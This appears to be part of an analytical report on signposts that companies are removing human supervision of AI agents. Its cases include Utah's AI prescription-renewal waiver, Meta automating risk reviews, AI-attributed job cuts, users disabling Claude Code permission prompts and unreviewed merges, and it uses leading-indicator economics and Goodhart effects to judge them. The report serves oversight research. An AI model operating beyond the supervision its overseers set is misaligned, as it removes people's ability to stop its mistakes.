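IDx had to pass a trial before any clinic could rely on its software alone, whereas Utah is collecting much of its evidence while patients use the product. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that the state should have demanded data on refills first. Utah's phase one partly meets this objection, since doctors check the AI before it acts alone. But this check is weaker than the one available for the eye test, which uses a photograph to answer one question and can be compared with experts'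 independent grading of the same eye. A renewal depends on what the patient remembers and chooses to say, and the doctor reads the same answers as the AI.

### How much a waiver reveals

In January the Utah Department of Commerce presented the pilot as a test of "autonomous AI", but doctors were still approving every renewal seven months later. Readers who took the label to mean that doctors were no longer involved could have corrected that by reading the agreement, which states when each kind of review is due to end. Doctronic can't change the terms without the state's written consent. Few companies publish anything comparable about their agents.

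The move to phase two would be the real signpost, because state officials would have to approve it after a public dispute with their own medical board and would share the blame if a patient were harmed. However, the office is not neutral, since fostering innovation is one of its three stated aims. Doctronic could also keep paying doctors to check renewals in advance after this was no longer required. The most useful figure in its monthly reports would therefore be the number of renewals sent to a pharmacy before any doctor had reviewed them.

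It is harder to judge whether the practice will spread. Utah has approved two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, to renew prescriptions under similar terms, and it mentions about 40 proposals for new pilots in its slides. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. But each Utah waiver covers one company and one product for a limited time, and the state can end it for any reason. The FDA told Perrone that it has not authorised any AI chatbots, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought its permission. A permanent law letting any qualified company renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval would be much better evidence of lasting change than another waiver, because a legislature would have to repeal it to require that approval again.

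## Meta, Klarna and Salesforce: review jobs removed and job cuts attributed to AI

Doctors in Utah's pilot were still approving every AI renewal after seven months. In 2025, Meta decided to have software do most of a comparable check, and later that year it laid off some of the staff who had done it. Most companies that mention AI when they cut jobs are removing people who did the work rather than people who checked it. Those cuts get far more attention but are much weaker evidence about supervision.

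### Meta's risk reviewers

For years, a team of Meta employees had to assess whether a new feature might violate privacy, harm children or spread harmful content before it could reach users. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met these requirements.

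People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. The product team decides whether to ask for a review.

Meta said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that its experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the decisions no person has assessed. Internal documents show that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. These accounts are compatible because a change in a sensitive area can still be minor, but somebody has to decide which changes are. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He added that some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking.

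Krieger's objection is strong. The AI system depends on what the product team writes in the questionnaire, and the team has an incentive to give answers that avoid delay. Doctronic's system similarly depends on what patients say about their health, but they have little reason to hide a condition such as a stomach ulcer. An audit after launch can't stop a harmful feature from reaching users. The critics' evidence is also limited, because several of them were anonymous and they were predicting harm from a process that had only just started.

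The documents suggest that Meta's Irish headquarters would keep making decisions about products and data in the European Union. The software is presumably just as capable there, so the exception probably reflects the EU's stricter rules for online platforms.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, gives no number, but Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports more than 100. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance, told staff that Meta had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process and needed fewer people. Saving money was probably part of the motive, since Meta also cut 600 jobs that week from Superintelligence Labs, its AI division. Still, Meta had begun rebuilding the review process about six months before the layoffs,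 which it would not have needed to do if it had only wanted an excuse for them.

This is one of the better signposts that supervision has been lost. The public learned of the plan and the layoffs from leaked documents, so Meta wasn't using them to impress customers. The layoffs also made the change harder to reverse. In August Meta could have sent projects back to its reviewers, but by November it would have had to hire replacements for some of them.

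However, the reviewers had been checking the plans of human product teams, not the actions of an AI agent. Meta's change is a case of machine review, and the system now working with less supervision is the AI reviewer. When it wrongly clears a feature, only the people who want to launch that feature might notice the mistake before launch.

Meta was making a similar change to content moderation. In a quarterly report quoted by Allyn and Bond, Meta wrote that language models were screening some posts out of human review when the company was "highly confident" that they broke no rules. This gave moderators more time for the rest. Moderators can keep their jobs under this arrangement even as people review a smaller share of posts.

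### Klarna's 700 agents

The Swedish payments company Klarna made the best-known claim about AI replacing customer-service workers. In February 2024 it said its chatbot, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 human agents, as Fortune (2024) reported. By November 2025 the figure had risen to 853, and Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the chatbot had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025).

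These figures convert the chatbot's workload into jobs, so they depend on how long a person would have taken to handle each request. In 2025 Siemiatkowski said the chatbot was handling about 1.3 million requests a month, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. That would be the work of about 680 people at 160 hours a month if each request took five minutes, or about 270 people if each took two. Two minutes could be realistic, since Siemiatkowski gives "did I pay Klarna?" as a typical question.

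In 2025 Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. Finextra reported this as a retreat, and Siemiatkowski conceded that the company had focused too much on cost. But he denied that the chatbot had failed and said it was getting more work. He could well be right on both points, since a chatbot can take over the easy questions while customers with harder ones complain that they can't reach a person.

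By February 2026 Klarna was recruiting service agents from among its own customers, who choose when to work. CX Dive reports that Siemiatkowski described human help as a "VIP experience" and AI as the cheap service that everyone gets. He still planned to reduce outsourcing and the company's headcount, which he expected to fall below 2,000 by 2030. Klarna has since deleted its 2024 press release about the 700 agents, according to CX Foundation (2026).

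Siemiatkowski also said that nobody had lost a job because of the chatbot. Klarna had bought customer service from outsourcing firms, and he said those firms moved the agents to other clients when Klarna needed fewer of them. If so, the 700 agents were never in Klarna's headcount, and its fall from 7,000 to 3,000, which CX Dive attributes to AI, must have come mostly from other kinds of work.

AI can't explain all of that fall either. In 2024 Klarna said it had shrunk from 5,000 employees to 3,800 over the previous year by not replacing people who left. So about 2,000 of the 4,000 jobs had gone before that year began, which was before Klarna launched the chatbot. Klarna had laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

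None of this shows how closely Klarna supervises its chatbot. The new human agents talk to customers who want a person, and nothing suggests that they approve the chatbot's replies. The return of human agents is evidence that the chatbot couldn't satisfy everyone, but the chatbot may still answer without anyone checking its replies first.

### Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

In 2025 Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that AI agents had let the company reduce its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce said that it was receiving fewer support cases and no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. It had also moved "hundreds" of employees to other work, including sales and professional services.

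Hundreds of transfers account for only part of the reduction of 4,000 people. Some of the others presumably left and weren't replaced, but Salesforce didn't say in its explanation how many it laid off, or whether contractors took over any of the work. Benioff also had a commercial reason to credit AI, because Salesforce sells the agents. Saying that they let the company manage with 4,000 fewer people advertises them to customers with support departments.

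In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it was cutting 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer phone calls, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the employees keep them.

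The bank's figure looks too small to justify the cuts even if it was accurate. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls are 333 hours of work, enough for about nine people working 37 hours a week. The calls would have to take 50 minutes each to occupy 45 people.

The bank's employees could check its claim because they saw the unanswered calls and the overtime. Outsiders could not have checked it from the announcement. Salesforce's staff may know just as much about where the work went, but they had no similar public dispute in which to reveal it.

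### How US job cuts are attributed to AI

The most quoted statistics on AI and layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 job cuts that US employers announced between January and November 2026. Employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 of these, or 21%, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That is 2.6 times as many AI-attributed cuts as in the same months of 2025. Employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023, when the firm began tracking it as a reason.

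The firm counts announced job cuts, partly from the mass-layoff notices that employers file with state labour departments. CME Group (2026) warns that the count doesn't separate immediate layoffs from later ones. It also includes some people who will accept early retirement. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) points out that employers give the reasons themselves, and that nobody independently measures what caused each cut.

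Each cut is also counted under only one reason, since the 24 categories in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June Layoffs Cool to 45,849, Down 53% From May* (2026) add up exactly to the total. If a company cuts 1,000 jobs because its sales have fallen and software can do some of the work, all 1,000 go into a single category. "Technological Update (automation)" is a separate category from AI, with 1,353 cuts in the first half of 2026 against 101,743 for AI. An employer that replaces clerks with ordinary software could appear under either, depending on what it calls the software.

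The share attributed to AI has swung wildly during the year. The figures for July and for August to October follow from subtracting the firm's running totals:

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Share attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | 7% |
| March | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 33% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 6% |
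| November | 75,321 | 28% |

The swings probably reflect which large employers announced cuts in a given month and how they explained them, since AI did not become worse at office work in August and then recover in November. In May, for example, technology companies announced 38,242 cuts, and employers attributed almost the same number, 38,579, to AI.

In November, the employers citing AI were no longer mainly technology companies. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer-goods makers and insurers were tying AI and automation to long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut 20% to 30% of its manufacturing and supply staff by 2030. This could be a sign that automation is spreading, but the company can revise its plan if the technology works less well than expected.

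### Did AI cause the cuts?

Economists have not found the mass replacement of workers that some headlines describe. "We are not seeing that in the labor data," Elena Magrini of the labour-market research firm Lightcast told Human Resources Director. CFi.CN reports that several studies have found no large-scale unemployment from AI so far, though they did find relatively more layoffs at large companies that had adopted AI and a greater effect on people early in their careers.

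National data can't show whether employers are telling the truth, because the cuts are too small a share of the workforce. The 142,393 cuts amount to less than 0.1% of a US labour force of about 170 million. Even if AI caused all of them, the effect on the unemployment rate, which was 4.1% in October, would be almost impossible to see. The result for large companies is more relevant, but companies that adopt AI early may also be those that had hired too many people or were under the most pressure to cut costs.

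Over-hiring is a particularly plausible alternative to AI as an explanation for job cuts in technology, which accounts for 26% of this year's announced cuts. Fortune (2025) quoted Andy Challenger in November as saying that some industries were correcting for the pandemic hiring boom while also facing weaker spending and rising costs. Technology companies hired heavily in that boom and were also early users of AI, so the two explanations are very hard to separate.

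Employers also cut jobs because of weak demand. They attributed a third of November's cuts to market and economic conditions, more than to AI. The true share could be higher, because telling investors that the company is using AI sounds much better than telling them it is losing customers. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* gives the extreme example of the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI.

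Employers attributed only 341 of 443,604 job cuts in the first half of 2026 to moving work abroad. This is weak evidence that offshoring is rare, since few companies want to announce that they are replacing American workers with cheaper ones overseas. Some offshored jobs may be counted under "restructuring", "cost-cutting" or AI.

AI can also lead to job cuts without doing any of the work those employees did. CME Group reports that Andy Challenger, commenting on April's total, said the money for those jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing them. If a company lays off 500 people to pay for computing, AI is the reason, but the layoffs are not evidence of what its agents can do.

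Other employers cut jobs in anticipation of what AI may do later. Commonwealth Bank seems to have done this over a period of weeks, and Procter & Gamble is planning years ahead. These cuts are evidence of what managers believe, and the managers may be wrong.

These explanations mostly suggest that the AI figures are too high, but some employers have reasons to play AI down. Siemiatkowski recalled that people were angry about Klarna's claim in 2024, and by 2026 he was stressing that nobody had lost a job. A company that sells to the public or negotiates with a union may prefer to call a cut caused by AI a restructuring. The totals are probably still too high, though nobody knows by how much.

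### What to check a year later

Layoffs are expensive for employers, who pay severance, lose people who know the work, and may have to hire again if they made a mistake. The expense is about the same whether AI or falling sales led to the layoffs, so by Spence's condition a layoff is a poor signal of which explanation is true. Employers can also attribute layoffs to AI at no extra expense.

Better evidence comes from checking who does the work a year later. Suppose a company with 1,000 support employees and 100 outsourced workers announces that AI will let it cut 400 jobs:

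| | Before | A year later, work moved | A year later, work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Outsourced workers | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Cases per month | 550,000 | 500,000 | 550,000 |
| Cases per person | 500 | 500 | 786 |

The company makes the same announcement in both outcomes. In the middle column, it has lost some customers and moved most of the work to another firm, and software does no more than before. In the last column, 700 people working at the old pace would handle only 350,000 cases, so software is probably handling most of the other 200,000. The remaining staff might also be working faster or leaving customers to wait, so an observer should check overtime and waiting times.

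Commonwealth Bank would have failed this test within a month. Klarna does better because, by Siemiatkowski's account, it uses fewer outsourced agents as well as fewer employees, but neither number may include gig workers who work for it the way Uber drivers work for Uber. Salesforce's figures don't show how much support work contractors do. Vendors' revenue from AI support agents that they charge for by result is a partial check on such claims, though it doesn't show how many people the buyer still employs.

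Work can stay automated for years and still be fully supervised. Suppose an agent answers 48,000 questions a day, which 1,920 employees used to answer at 25 a day each. The company could cut 1,820 of those jobs and still have a person approve every reply, if the remaining 100 employees spent one minute reading each one before it went out. Elevator operators both ran the car and watched over it, so removing them ended both tasks. Cutting support jobs doesn't show whether people still check the agent's replies.

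Cuts to reviewers bear directly on supervision, but they are easy to miss. Meta's cut of more than 100 risk staff was only about 0.1% of its workforce. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 54,836 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025, and Meta's would be hard to notice in that total even if all of them were included. Someone looking for lost supervision should therefore search for cuts to particular jobs, such as risk reviewers, content moderators and software testers, and then check whether anyone else has taken over those workers' power to stop mistakes.

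## The order in which the signposts appear and how hard each is to fake

Cuts to reviewers' jobs reveal a lot about supervision but are hard to find. Many other signposts are easier to find but also easier to fake. The table compares nine of them on the four questions: who bears the loss, whether outsiders can check, how quietly the change can be reversed, and whether hidden workers could produce the same appearance.

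| Signpost | Who loses if it misleads? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to reverse quietly? | Could hidden human work produce it? | Hard to fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor claims | Mostly the buyer | Rarely | No | Yes | No |
| Intervention rates | Mostly the buyer | Only with fixed definitions | No | Yes, if the count omits some helpers | No |
| Changed defaults | The vendor takes some blame | Yes | Yes, users notice | Hardly | Yes |
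| Merge without review | The company and its customers | On public projects | Yes, on public projects | Yes, people can read without commenting | Partly |
| Production write access | The company that grants it | Published defaults only | No | Yes, someone may watch each action | Partly |
| Payment per result | The vendor, if its costs exceed the fee | The price, but not the costs | Partly | Approving is cheap, doing the work is not | Partly |
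| Insurance | The insurer | The offer, but seldom the claims | Partly | Yes, customers may check everything | Yes |
| Regulators' waivers | Officials, the company and the public | Yes, if the terms are public | Yes | Yes, the company may keep its checkers | Yes |
| Job cuts | Workers, and employers who must rehire | The number, but not the reason | Yes | Yes, through contractors | Partly |

### Placings open to dispute

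A signpost can be hard to fake and still show little about supervision. Cowbell does sell its policy, but a firm can buy it and still check every payment. Utah did sign its agreement with Doctronic, yet doctors there were still approving every renewal seven months after the launch. So insurance and waivers are weaker evidence than their entries in the last column suggest. They show only that somebody is willing to allow or insure unsupervised operation.

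Changed defaults deserve their place in this order even though they are easy to reverse, because a company can't reverse them quietly. Anthropic withdrew Claude Code's 60-second timeout after two versions and could restore permission prompts just as fast, but every new session would show the change. Their weakness is that they don't show whether users still watch the agent or check its work later.

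Merging without review is an unusual signpost because a company might fake it in either direction. It can claim that nobody reads its code in order to look advanced, or have staff approve changes without reading them in order to look careful.

Job cuts would rank higher if the table counted only cuts to reviewers' jobs. Meta's layoffs of risk staff removed people who could have stopped a launch, while customer-service layoffs remove people who did the work. Intervention rates would also rank higher if an outside body set the definition and counted everyone who might step in.

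None of the nine is as good as a robotaxi's empty driver's seat, which is both easy to see and dangerous to fake.

### How economists decide what leads and what lags

Economists have spent almost a century looking for statistics that change direction before the economy does. They call a statistic leading if it usually turns before a recession or recovery, coincident if it turns at about the same time, and lagging if it turns afterwards. To classify a statistic, they date each turn in the economy, then count how often the statistic turned earlier.

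Moore (1950), in *Criteria for Selecting Indicators*, explains why the count matters as well as the proportion. He assumed that a statistic with no special foresight would still lead at any given turn with a probability of 0.43, roughly the average in his data. The chance that it would lead at four or more of six turns is then:

15 × 0.43⁴ × 0.57² + 6 × 0.43⁵ × 0.57 + 0.43⁶ = 0.223

So a useless statistic would have more than a one-in-five chance of leading at two thirds of the turns. Over 21 turns, its chance of leading at 14 or more would be only 2.5%. Moore warned that these probabilities are rough, partly because they treat successive business cycles as independent.

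The history of unattended machines provides far fewer cases. Technology came before the attendant's removal in all four (elevators, metro trains, ship engine rooms and the third cockpit seat). By Moore's method, a given signpost would come before the removal in all four by chance only 3% of the time. But someone who tried nine unrelated signposts would have about a 27% chance of finding at least one with a perfect record. Most of the nine also have no counterpart in the older cases. For example, nobody priced elevator rides by successful result.

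Even an indicator with a long record can stop being reliable. Moore found that railway freight lagged at all eight peaks he could match before 1913, then led at four later peaks and lagged at only two. *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1992) examined 45 indicators and found that almost all had failed to forecast the 1990 recession. The few that succeeded had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s. Stock and Watson's own experimental index missed the sharp declines in autumn 1990, partly because it relied on financial data and monetary policy was not especially tight before that recession. A signpost that works for coding agents could similarly fail in medicine, where different things hold back the move to unsupervised operation.

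An indicator's good track record needs an explanation. *Why the Leading Indicators Really Do Lead* points out that many leading indicators record decisions that take time to have effects. For example, a factory orders a machine months before anyone uses it. Likewise, a company has to give an agent access before the agent can act alone, and it usually waits to see how the agent performs before it closes the department that used to do the work.

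There is also no agreed way to date when a company stopped supervising its agents, as there is for US recessions, which a committee of economists dates. One workable definition is the first month in which most of an agent's consequential actions take effect before anyone can stop them. Outsiders could apply it only if companies published records of how they supervise their agents.

Slow publication makes this harder, because a signpost that changes early is no use as a warning if its figures come out a year later. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*, a guide from the research organisation that took over the official US indexes in 1995, requires indicators to appear promptly and rejects quarterly figures as too slow. Much of the evidence on agents is poor by that standard. The best count of unreviewed merges ends in February 2026, before Anthropic and GitHub let their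 agents approve changes.

### Why capability is a precondition

Capability tests come first, but they are not signposts of unsupervised operation. METR tests the same public models whether or not buyers supervise them, so a better score is about equally likely either way. A better score does raise the starting estimate of how likely unsupervised operation is, because a company is more likely to leave an agent alone if the agent can finish the job.

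That precondition is now much easier to meet. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude for METR that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

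"Unaided" means that nobody stepped in during the task, though someone may still have checked the result before anyone used it. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, as *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) notes. Agents are also much better at some jobs than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of the complex tasks in coding for inference (running trained models).

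METR rates models by the length of task they complete half the time. The trend in that length is more certain than its exact level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed earlier METR data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human completion times were systematically off by as much as people normally differ from one another, the task lengths would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

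Benchmark tasks are also tidier than office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is 33 times as long in benchmark-based estimates as in OpenAI's internal work. If this is even roughly right, the deployment overhang is smaller than benchmarks suggest, and some of the remaining supervision is justified.

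Unsupervised operation doesn't strictly require a capable agent either, because a careless company can leave a poor one unsupervised. Cruise, for example, ran cars without safety drivers before the cars were ready. Such operation is unlikely to last, since companies bring back human supervision after accidents.

### A likely sequence

The dated cases suggest the order below for work in which a company can act without asking a regulator first.

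| Place | Change | Why it would come here | A dated example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability tests improve | Delegating work to a weak agent doesn't pay | METR's estimates for 2025 and 2026 |
| 2 | Users switch off prompts | One person can do it in seconds | A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions by June 2026 |
| 3 | The vendor changes the default | It has seen what users already do | Claude Code, August 2026 |
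| 4 | Agents get narrow write access | The company can limit the damage | AWS's operations agent, June 2026, with approval |
| 5 | Code merges without review | The team needs good tests and few reverts | The Claude Code team, by October 2026 |
| 6 | Contracts charge per result | The vendor needs to know its costs and success rate | Salesforce's Help Agent, July 2026 |
| 7 | Insurers name agents and cover them | They want tests or claims data | Cowbell, November 2026 |
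| 8 | Rules and staffing change | Both are slow to change and expensive to undo | Ship rules in 1984, elevator operators by the 1960s |

Users' settings and vendors' defaults are the leading indicators. Write access and unreviewed merges roughly coincide with the shift, because an agent is already operating unsupervised if nobody approves or checks its changes. Contracts, insurance, rules and staffing should lag, since the people who decide on them usually want to see a track record first.

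The dates support this order only loosely. AWS added its feature before Anthropic changed the default. Other examples fit much worse: Intercom was charging per resolved case in 2023, StrongDM's team stopped reviewing code in July 2025, and ElevenLabs announced its insurance six months before the new default. The order is better supported within a single field, such as coding. Many users there were avoiding prompts before Anthropic stopped showing them by default, and Anthropic began selling AI approval of pull requests only after that. StrongDM's team is the exception because it was new and had no old procedure to remove.

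Payment per result came early in customer service because Intercom didn't need a high success rate to offer it. Its AI agent, Fin, resolved only 30% of cases at launch, but Intercom could pass the rest to the buyer's staff without charging for them. A vendor can therefore charge per result as soon as it knows its costs, so this signpost's place in the order is the least certain.

Job cuts can also come too early. Commonwealth Bank, for instance, had to withdraw its cuts within weeks. Cuts to reviewers fit the sequence better. Meta, for example, began to automate its risk reviews before it laid off some of the people who did them.

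Regulators move first where acting without permission is illegal. Utah had to waive its rules before Doctronic could renew a prescription without a doctor's approval, and California required Waymo to get a permit at each step. Arizona required no special permit, so Waymo could run cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat in 2017. A waiver in medicine is therefore an early sign of unsupervised operation, while a new rule about office agents would probably come after they were already working unsupervised.

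### Why combinations matter

Economists seldom rely on one indicator. An old rule of thumb predicts a recession whenever the main US leading index falls for three months in a row. The Conference Board lists 13 such warnings between 1959 and 2000, four of which came more than a year before the next recession. A better rule also requires a steep fall over six months and a decline in more than half of the index's ten components. It signaled all six recessions, with one clear false alarm and two borderline ones, though in 1981 and 1990 the signal came only as the downturn began. Anderson and Erceg (1989), in *Forecasting turning points with leading indicators*, concluded that the index is much more useful in combination with other indicators.

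Combining signposts helps only if one could have appeared without the others. Suppose three signposts each have a likelihood ratio of 3 on their own, and an observer is initially 30% confident that a company has stopped supervising its agents.

| Evidence | Combined ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One signpost | 3 | 56% |
| Three from one vendor announcement | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 | 56% |
| A default, an insurer's terms and an outside audit | 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 | 84% |
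| Three fully independent signposts | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 92% |

In the second row, a vendor that makes one of the claims always makes the other two, whether or not they are true, so the other two provide no further evidence. For example, if Intercom announced a higher resolution rate and a bigger guarantee on the same day, both might depend on the same new way of counting silent customers.

The third row depends on the later signposts keeping some of their value. Insurers and auditors have different motives from the vendor, but both may depend on information the vendor supplies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of AI research, not supervision, shows how far this dependence can go. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.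 METR could still disclose the redactions, which is better than a silent omission, but readers can't check the evidence themselves.

The signposts also have to concern the same company. The Institute for Security and Technology raises its warning level for loss of control when three or more indicators converge "in a single case". A new default at Anthropic, payment per result at Intercom and layoffs at Meta are evidence about the industry, but together they don't show that any one company has stopped supervising an agent.

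The signposts also have to cover every form of supervision. An observer might be 95% sure that people no longer approve an agent's actions, 80% sure that nobody watches it live, and 40% sure that nobody checks its results in time. The observer can then be at most 40% sure that the agent is unsupervised, because all three must be true. More evidence about approvals won't raise that limit.

### Signs of reversal

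Companies can bring supervision back, and when they do the evidence is often good. A vendor gains little from advertising that its agent needs more human help than before. Useful signs include:

- a default that returns to asking before each action
- a merge rule that again requires a person's approval
- an insurer that makes human approval a condition of cover
- job advertisements for reviewers whose posts a company had cut

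One such change may only be a pause. The Conference Board judges a fall in its leading index by how long it lasts, how large it is and how many components share it, and the same approach works here. Amazon's new peer review after the Kiro incident was a restriction at one company, and Waymo's withdrawal from freeways lasted just over two months. If several vendors restored approvals for ordinary tasks and kept them for a year, that would be strong evidence of a general retreat.

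Supervision may not return in the reverse order of its removal. The US leading index turned 8 to 20 months before recessions but only 1 to 10 months before recoveries, so even a good indicator's lead time can depend on the direction of change. Companies will probably restore supervision of agents faster than they removed it, because a single accident can prompt them to act. Replit announced separate databases within 72 hours of an accident. But insurers can usually change their terms only when policies come up for renewal, and a company that has dismissed its reviewers may need months to hire and train new ones.

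Klarna's return to hiring people doesn't belong on the list, because the new staff serve customers and don't appear to supervise the chatbot.

### When vendors know which signposts people watch

Goodhart's law is a serious objection to any list of signposts. Once buyers or investors reward a sign, vendors have a reason to produce it whether or not the underlying change has happened. Imagine 100 vendors, 20 of which have truly unsupervised agents:

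| | Truly unsupervised vendors that show the sign | Other vendors that show it | Share of signs that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before buyers reward the sign | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 71% |
| After buyers reward it | 16 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 29% |

The sign becomes more common among the truly unsupervised vendors as well, but its likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 1.6.

Narrower definitions don't fully solve this. California's new hard-braking counts use a threshold of 5 metres per second squared, so a car that never brakes harder than 4.9 would never appear in them, even when a harder stop would have been safer.

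Buyers want an agent that needs no staff, while regulators and insurers may want a named person in charge. A vendor can satisfy both by advertising autonomy and employing someone to click "approve", so it is worth comparing what it tells each audience. Intercom advertises the share of cases that its agent Fin resolves, but tells customers in its contract not to rely on Fin's output without checking it.

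Secret tests, such as the part of Apollo Research's test set that Anthropic never saw, are harder to optimize for. But the public can't inspect them and has to trust whoever runs them.

The signposts most likely to stay reliable are those that get harder to fake as a company uses its agents more. Waymo's empty driver's seats are still good evidence after years of attention from journalists, investors and regulators, because a company with bad software can't drive millions of miles without hitting things. Office agents have no exact equivalent. The closest is probably an insurer that keeps renewing policies on unsupervised agents after it has paid claims for their mistakes, because it would lose more money with every policy if it had misjudged the risk.
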